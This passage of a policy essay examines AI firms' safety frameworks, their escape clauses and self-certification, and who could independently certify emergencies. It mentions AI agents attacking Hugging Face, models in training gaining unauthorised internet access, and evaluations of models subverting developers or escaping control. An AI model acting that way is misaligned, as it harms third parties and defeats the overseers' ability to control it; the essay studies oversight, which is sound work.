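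A firm also can't estimate its marginal risk without knowing how good its rivals' safeguards are, and rivals keep many of the details secret. So it has to make a very uncertain judgment while knowing which answer would suit it, as the participants in the lawsuit experiments did.

### Version 3.0 drops the promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In version 3.0, the firm promises to keep its existing protections whatever its competitors do. For more dangerous models, it now only recommends much stronger measures for the industry as a whole, such as security that could stop thieves working for a government, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

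The general promise to pause has gone. Anthropic replaced it with narrower promises that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
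- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match their protections, and will delay development if it has to.
- If a rival adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's default. The company used to start with strong protections, which it could lower if rivals didn't have similar ones. It now starts with weaker protections, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

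The change also means that the firm now benefits from uncertainty about its rivals. Suppose Anthropic has three rivals with highly capable models, all three are careful, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting strong evidence that any given one is. If those chances are independent, it has a 34% chance of getting that evidence for all three. About two-thirds of the time, its promise to match them wouldn't apply, even though every rival had behaved well. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. If Amodei is right that the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart, its promise to wait when it has a clear lead will seldom apply either.

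### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to justify changing the rule in advance. The firm had apparently never needed its existing escape clause. Making such a change early and in public has some merit, since people tend to judge worse in a hurry.

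In a post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing those tests didn't prove that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it could hardly persuade them while it was unsure whether its models had crossed one.

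Some of the later protections might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also thought sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely", according to Williams and Freund.

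Anthropic's further reason directly concerns self-serving judgment. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could trigger very costly protections or a pause. This gave the firm an incentive not to declare it, which might give outsiders a false picture of the danger.

Anthropic (2026) made one such judgment on 10 February, when it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI that could fully do the job of a junior researcher at the company. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. But it admitted that ruling out that the threshold had been crossed was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its rewritten policy of 24 February removed that threshold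 and kept only a higher one.

Anthropic says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the protections as a precaution rather than simply using the uncertainty to its advantage. It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, which covered some of the same issues.

Requiring less of a company after it makes a declaration removes its reason to avoid making one, but also removes much of the declaration's purpose. If the flood town no longer evacuated people when its engineer announced a flood, she would have no reason to hold back a warning, but her warnings would save very few people. Version 3.0 doesn't go that far, because some protections still follow when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic could instead have kept the stricter requirements and let somebody else decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

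Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have paused as promised, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its marginal risk was small "even when it wasn't". Or it could have dropped the promise openly and explained why, which they prefer. They also like the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the danger of its models every three to six months and explain why it went ahead with them.

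Williams and Freund still think that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted similar policies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs without becoming more open. They say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" because the new system relies mostly on the firm's own reporting.

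The case for the third option is slightly overstated. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its marginal risk is low, so it still has the same incentive to underestimate that risk, although it must at least publish the argument.

### What a promise loses when its author can revise it

A precommitment is a decision that limits what someone can decide later, usually made because they expect to be tempted. Suppose the flood contractor promises in spring not to call for demolition unless the river gauge reaches four metres. In autumn it reads 3.8 metres, he has a loan to repay, and he can think of several good reasons why four metres was too high. The promise was supposed to keep such reasons out of the decision. If he can lower the threshold whenever he likes, the town is relying on his judgment in autumn, as it would have without a promise. Haisley and Weber's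 experiment on unknown odds gives some support for setting rules before anyone knows which answer will suit them.

Other people also plan around a promise. An engineer may have joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause, and a legislator may have seen less need for a law because they believed AI firms would stop themselves. By the time Anthropic revised the promise, the engineer might have spent years building its models, and the legislator might have moved on to other issues.

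A safety policy can be useful even if the company that wrote it can revise it. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy and must publish the new text with a list of changes. It says the old policy worked as a "forcing function" that made staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. To comply with level 3, for instance, they built better filters to block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, but they think the promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate protections.

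Revising a safety policy can also be sensible. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this forced its teams to rush. It finished one round three days late, then changed the interval to six months. Firms should be able to change bad rules, so the timing and direction of a change matter more than whether one occurred.

Some changes came shortly before a rule would have begun to cost money. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below, though the same update added a higher threshold for weapons. On 14 May it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that run its models. It put level 3 protections into effect that month.

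Anthropic argued that terrorists were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to get the model from an employee who stole it. This may well be right, just as the contractor may be right about 3.8 metres, but an outsider should be more suspicious of a reason that appears just as the rule is about to apply.

### Revisions after version 3.0

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and some of the changes limited its freedom. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body, can demand an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers, powers it received in April. The firm must also now disclose each place where it has redacted a published report. However, it now has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff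 with ordinary clearance.

Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the policy didn't require it, and that it had always been free to pause. The training delay it announced in November shows that it can slow down without having promised to, but it is also free to continue when the policy doesn't require a pause.

The threshold for automated AI research changed too. Since July, Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. AI tools that only make up for a slowdown from other causes don't count.

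METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is almost exactly at this threshold. The estimate was uncertain and covered only well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole, so an honest person could conclude either that the threshold had been met or that it hadn't. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, have the final say on the company's risk assessments.

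### OpenAI's clause and the Astra decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability to have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

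In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause that lets it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said that it wouldn't release anything above "medium risk".

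Under the clause, OpenAI would first confirm that the rival's release had changed the level of risk, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, which applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold. But if the rival has no safeguards, very weak ones would be enough for OpenAI's to be stronger.

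In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring alone added about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs.

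OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

A company judging its own case doesn't always choose the convenient answer. OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model required stronger safety guardrails, even though the extra protections might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Amelia Glaese, the vice president who oversees its safety work (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*).

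The announcement also had benefits, since it signaled to customers that Astra was extremely powerful, and OpenAI planned to offer it "soon" to a limited group. The attack on Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra, had also made it harder for OpenAI to play down its models' abilities.

It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the escape clause. The question matters more than it did in 2025, when no OpenAI model had reached the Critical level. If the clause stays and a rival releases something like Astra without protections, OpenAI could have grounds to relax its own.

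OpenAI has also described its internal checks more loosely over time. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said that the Safety Advisory Group "reviews both reports" on a model's capabilities and safeguards. By November 2026, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. The newer description covers every stage from training to release, so it may include many routine decisions that don't need a full review, but an optional review still protects people less than a required one.

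### Who decides under each clause

| Clause | Trigger | Who judges | Who must be told | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it | Anthropic, with its board's approval | Governments, which it must consult, and the public as far as possible | The board can refuse; governments and the trust can only advise |
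| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves | The US government, which it would urge to regulate | The board can refuse; the trust can only advise |
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic relies partly on its marginal risk being low | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The public, in a report with some parts removed | The board and the trust can each refuse if the argument plays a "major role" |
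| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, on the advisory group's recommendation | The public | A board committee oversees the decision |

Under every clause, the firm that would benefit does the certifying. Anthropic's trust used to only advise and can now block a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about what the policy means, presumably including what counts as a "major role". None of the clauses gives a veto to a government or to anyone chosen by the public that bears the risk.

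### How far this fits Shue's pattern

Anthropic's history looks a lot like the pattern Shue described, in which a permission for rare emergencies becomes routine. Anthropic started with an exception for rogue states and extended it to competitors about a year later. By 2026 most of its stronger protections depended on what competitors did, so it no longer needed an exception. At each step, Anthropic made the judgment itself and stood to gain.

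Shue predicted that people who held a permission would use it more and more, but Anthropic seems never to have used its escape clause before replacing it.

Anthropic was also much less secretive than the CIA was about its programme. It published each version of its policy, and critics such as Williams and Freund could examine the rewrite within weeks. They also stress that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. Still, Anthropic's critics can only complain, and its staff gain when the firm keeps building.

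Competition could explain the changes without any self-serving bias. An impartial person in charge of Anthropic might have concluded that pausing unilaterally would let somebody worse take the lead. If competition was the reason, one would expect the firm to drop promises that could put it behind its rivals and to keep or strengthen the rest. The new powers for the trust fit that explanation, because they do little to slow Anthropic down.

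Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left out some other commitments. Williams and Freund list promises it could easily have made on its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. Neither would have let a rival overtake it. Leaving them out is still only weak evidence of bias, because companies avoid binding commitments for many reasons.

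Bias can also exaggerate the real pressure from rivals. Anthropic has to estimate how close they are and how careless they will be, and someone who wants to keep building may honestly overestimate both. Anthropic's reasons would be easier to judge if governments imposed common rules or rivals adopted strong protections of their own. If the company really dropped its promise to pause because of competition, it should then be willing to make the promise again.

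## Who could certify an emergency instead

When an AI firm's safety policy has an escape clause, the firm itself decides whether the clause applies. Somebody else could decide, and people have designed such arrangements for wars, terrorism and pollution. A good certifier would pass five tests:

- Independence from the gain. The certifier gets no money, power or vindication from saying yes, and doesn't owe its job to anyone who does.
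- Competence. It can tell a real emergency from a false one.
- Access to the facts. It sees the evidence for itself, and not only a summary that the interested party wrote.
- Power to refuse. If it says no, the act doesn't go ahead.
- Speed. It can answer before the catastrophe would arrive.

A certifier will struggle to meet all of these criteria. In the flood town, a state inspector on a fixed salary is more independent than the demolition contractor, but she may live three hours away. How much that delay matters depends on the decision. An AI firm loses money while it waits for someone to check whether its model has crossed a safeguard threshold, but people may drown if the flood is real and the town has to wait for permission to flatten the street.

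### Dictators, supermajorities and warrants

The Roman Republic gave the power to declare an emergency and the power to act on it to different people. *The Law of the Exception* (2004), by John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, describes the procedure. The Senate advised that Rome needed a dictator, and one of the two consuls, the elected heads of government, named him. The dictator had sweeping powers for up to six months, but he couldn't appoint himself or change the constitution. A consul who named a dictator was giving himself a superior, so he had a good reason not to do it lightly.

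A Roman dictatorship could be very short. In Livy's history, Cincinnatus left his farm to become dictator, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day.

In modern France, the president both declares an emergency and uses the emergency powers. Article 16 of the constitution requires him to consult others first, but he doesn't need their consent. Charles de Gaulle invoked Article 16 in April 1961, after a group of generals seized power in Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

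The Roman system was less independent than it looks, because senators and consuls came from the same small class. They sometimes named dictators to put down unrest among poorer citizens, who had little say in whether the unrest was an emergency. The time limit worked only while powerful men respected it. In 82 BC, after his army took Rome, Sulla became dictator with no fixed term, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

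The law professor Bruce Ackerman concentrated on how to end an emergency. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed that after a terrorist attack a president could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature had met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, so people with a motive to find mistakes would see the secret evidence.

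In a chamber of 100 members, 21 could end the emergency after about six months. This is a strong veto, and it could do harm if the danger were real and those 21 were stubborn. The early votes are a much weaker check, because frightened legislators tend to agree with one another. Within a week of the attacks of September 2001, Congress had authorised force against those responsible by 98 votes to none in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. Most of those voting were relying on the same few briefings.

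Ackerman's rising majorities would suit the emergencies that AI firms describe, which could last for years. Anthropic's 2024 clause let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was careless, and the permission had no end date. If it had lapsed every two months unless a growing share of some outside body agreed to renew it, Anthropic would have had to keep persuading more people.

Alan Dershowitz, an American lawyer, proposed in *Why Terrorism Works* (2002) that interrogators should need a judge's warrant before they torture anyone. He expects officials to torture in a ticking-bomb case whatever the law says, so he would rather have an independent person decide beforehand and leave a written record. A judge gains nothing by approving a request, can answer within hours and has the power to refuse.

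But the judge would hear only the interrogators' side, because the captive would have no lawyer in the room, and the judge couldn't independently investigate the bomb threat. Judges in this position approve nearly everything. The American court that authorises secret surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists granted more than 18,000 applications between 1979 and 2004 and rejected four.

That figure slightly understates the court's scrutiny. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, said in 2013 that about 24% of applications over a recent three-month period had changed in substance after the court questioned them. Officials may also have dropped weak applications before a judge saw them. Still, the torture team in the earlier example tortured about 20 people by mistake for every real bomber. A judge who refused one application in 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance of saving any of those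 20.

A judge also has the same incentive as an interrogator to err toward allowing torture, because the public is far more likely to hear about a wrong refusal than a wrong approval. Even Steinhoff opposes torture warrants, and Shue's argument about institutions applies to them too.

### What happens when firms pay their checkers

In Gujarat, a state in western India, many factories had to submit a yearly pollution audit by an auditor they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

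Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

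Some of the same auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. But the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

A similar system for AI would need a fund that every frontier firm paid into and a public body that assigned evaluators to firms. It would be harder to run than Gujarat's because only a few groups in the world can evaluate a frontier model properly, while Gujarat had plenty of auditors. A second engineer can repeat a chimney measurement, but two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish or close a factory.

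A simpler remedy is to let the interested party keep paying the checker but require the checker to disclose the payment. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins only briefly, from a distance, and guessed how much money it held. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had looked at the jar more closely.

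Advisers paid more for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew about it discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than guessers who didn't know.

The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount what they said, or because they felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. Either could happen when an AI firm opens an essay by admitting its commercial interest. The admission is still useful to readers who, unlike the guessers, can check the evidence elsewhere. Having to disclose can also deter conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they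 would otherwise have to disclose it.

### Boards and trusts

The firms' own overseers have the best access to the facts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can block a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. This makes them more independent than most company directors, though they rely on Anthropic's staff for most of what they know about its models.

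At OpenAI, this job belongs to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025 that the committee could halt a model's release. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page very hostile to OpenAI. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September. The campaigners call Christiano's appointment the bare minimum the agreement required. That is harsh, since OpenAI could have met the requirement by appointing someone much less worried about AI.

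A power to halt is useful only if the committee hears about trouble in time. Not For Private Gain (2026) traces the July attack on Hugging Face to models in training finding a way to get unauthorised access to the internet, a problem that began two months before OpenAI disclosed it.

### Evaluators inside the firms

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised to match him. Both firms had started by December, but on very different terms.

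On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR employee-level access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. METR may then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That right is valuable because Anthropic had earlier redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

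METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the firm's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR has long relied mainly on donations and says that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Its staff could still have a non-financial interest in what they find. Like the engineers in the flood office, some of them probably chose the job because they expected danger, and finding it would prove them right.

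OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and will assess four claims:

1. Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Tough testing doesn't bring out such subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
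4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and their work but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

The main complaint is about access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot much more restrictive than "employee level". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report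 something alarming might well give up.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also has a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a stolen model could do a lot of harm. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves individual members of the assessors' teams too, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October.

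Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI made a useful concession by letting Apollo report any refusal to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These rules help readers see when OpenAI has withheld information, though they don't always prevent it from doing so.

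ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will use its own software to study OpenAI's models during training and help debug them, and that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for its work. Goodfire will also publish findings, but a company helping to improve a product is poorly placed to declare that the product shouldn't exist.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, because criminals could exploit a flaw published before it is fixed. It would be a bad rule for a finding that a model is too dangerous to keep training, because the point of publishing that finding would be to make the firm stop.

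Even experts with good access may not have enough time. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He works for a security firm, but the difference in numbers supports his claim, since Anthropic has thousands of people and machines producing things for those six to read.

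Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. Those examiners work for an authority that can fine a bank or restrict what it does, whereas METR can only publish its findings. A bad report might scare off customers or push legislators to act, but Anthropic could continue training anyway. Both firms also let evaluators in voluntarily, so they may not invite back one who causes too much trouble.

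### What governments can stop

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September and agreed to work with independent evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and each firm can choose its own evaluator. Gujarat's factories were in roughly the same position before the experiment, except that the law required them to submit an audit.

The British government runs and pays for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests several firms' models, often before release. It is more independent of the firms than an auditor they hire, and it has strong technical staff. But it needs the firms' agreement to get access, and it has no legal power to block a model.

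In the United States, AI developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. These agencies know a lot about hacking and can keep secrets, but they may also want to use the capabilities they are screening for. The president they answer to has stressed winning the AI race with China, so it would be awkward for them to announce that America's best model should stay switched off.

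Governments can also lack the competence to certify an emergency. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a policy blog post, recounts how the Trump administration hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then fired him within days. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model and couldn't communicate with other agencies. A legal power to stop training would be nearly useless to a centre under those restrictions.

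The European Commission has the strongest powers of any certifier discussed here. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and tell a firm to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If a firm refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. Three per cent is about eleven days' revenue, so a firm that believed it was racing for superintelligence might just pay the fine. The Commission also has little power over a model trained in California and never offered to Europeans.

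American states have worked on outside audits and certification. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write several recent and pending state laws, including Illinois's SB 315, into federal law. California legislators introduced two bills in 2025. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would get some protection from lawsuits in return. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct.

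Under SB 813, developers could choose among the approved certifiers, and a certifier known for strictness might lose customers. Registration under AB 1405 would help expose dishonest auditors, but auditors would still depend on the firms that hire them. Any law that requires an audit but lets the audited firm pick the auditor has this weakness.

| Arrangement | Who picks and funds the checker | What the checker can stop |
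|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees choose their successors and have no financial stake | Decisions that depend heavily on marginal risk |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | A board that mostly overlaps with the company's | The release of a model |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic picks; METR relies mainly on donations | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI picks, and provides tools and computing to at least one | Nothing |
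| White House accord | Each firm picks its own | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Nothing |
| SB 813, as introduced | The developer picks from bodies the state has approved | It can withdraw a certificate, but not the model |
| European Commission | The EU | Supply of the model in Europe |

Amodei's November plan goes further. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine advanced models, and the authorities could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities, according to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom. A firm would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try this itself, but with a wait of only 14 days.

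This plan would fill the biggest gap in the table by letting somebody outside the firm say no. For now, Anthropic judges for itself. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company will extend its current training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The plan would depend on how the law assigned and paid the licensed testers. Some sceptics also think doomsday warnings could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" a bigger danger than an AI takeover.

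### OpenAI's shared limits

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that all frontier firms share a limit on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Firms could relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards. The first test would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

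They suggest tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability a model gives to each word that actually comes next, the model's perplexity over *N* words is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*). A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has begun to publish its own scores, although they are commercially sensitive.

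Like a chimney reading, a perplexity measurement can be repeated by an outsider, provided they have access to the model. All the firms would have to use the same text, and somebody would have to keep it out of their training data. A firm might also make a model much better at hacking, by rewarding it for successful attacks, without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, presumably for reasons like these.

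Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that firms comply, or what would happen to a firm that didn't. According to NDTV Profit, Altman wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become. Society as a whole can't read a perplexity score or inspect a safeguard, so a specific body would have to. Until somebody names one, each firm would presumably decide for itself whether its safeguards were adequate.

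OpenAI has gone further elsewhere, calling for mandatory national regulation and for governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports giving public institutions the means to evaluate models before deployment. A government certifier would therefore fit what OpenAI says it wants. In the same document, OpenAI promised to soon publish concrete proposals for pacing AI development.

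The online post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes a stricter rule, that development should halt once an independent body finds that AI can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months. Setting the threshold in advance would help, but the evaluators would need a large set of two-month tasks and reliable estimates of how long people take to do them, both of which would be expensive to produce.

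### Who would check the emergency itself

Nearly all of these checkers assess how dangerous one firm's models are. None of them has the job of testing the firm's claim that it must go ahead because others would do worse. To test that claim, a certifier would have to compare the safeguards of several rival firms and estimate how fast China is developing AI.

METR has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to make part of the comparison if both firms let it. It has no access to Chinese laboratories. Intelligence agencies may know more about those, but they work for governments that hope to win the race. So the certifier that knows the most about a rival country is likely to be one of the least independent.

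A panel of experts from several countries, including some with no frontier AI firm, would have less to gain from certifying an emergency. Governments would have to share secrets with the panel, and they might refuse. The panel would be slow, but a firm usually spends months preparing to train a new model, so it could ask for a ruling at the start.

The people exposed to the risk have hardly any part in these arrangements. If AI could kill everyone, that includes people in Nairobi and Dhaka, who can't vote for Congress or the European Parliament and don't own shares in Anthropic. By Estlund's reasoning, experts wouldn't be entitled to accept the danger on these people's behalf just because they know the most about it.

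Some elected politicians would take the choice away from the firms on the public's behalf. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a permanent ban, nobody could get permission by declaring an emergency. But somebody would still have to decide whether a particular model counted as superintelligent, and a firm would lose billions of dollars if the answer were yes.

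Giving every exposed group a veto would make refusal almost certain, as explained in the earlier calculation about unanimous consent. A milder design would put members of the public, chosen by lot like jurors, on the body that hears a firm's claim. They could question the experts and the firm, and a majority of them could force a delay of, say, 60 days while someone else examined the evidence. This could also delay a firm facing a real emergency, so the panel would need a faster procedure for when the danger was imminent and plain to outsiders.
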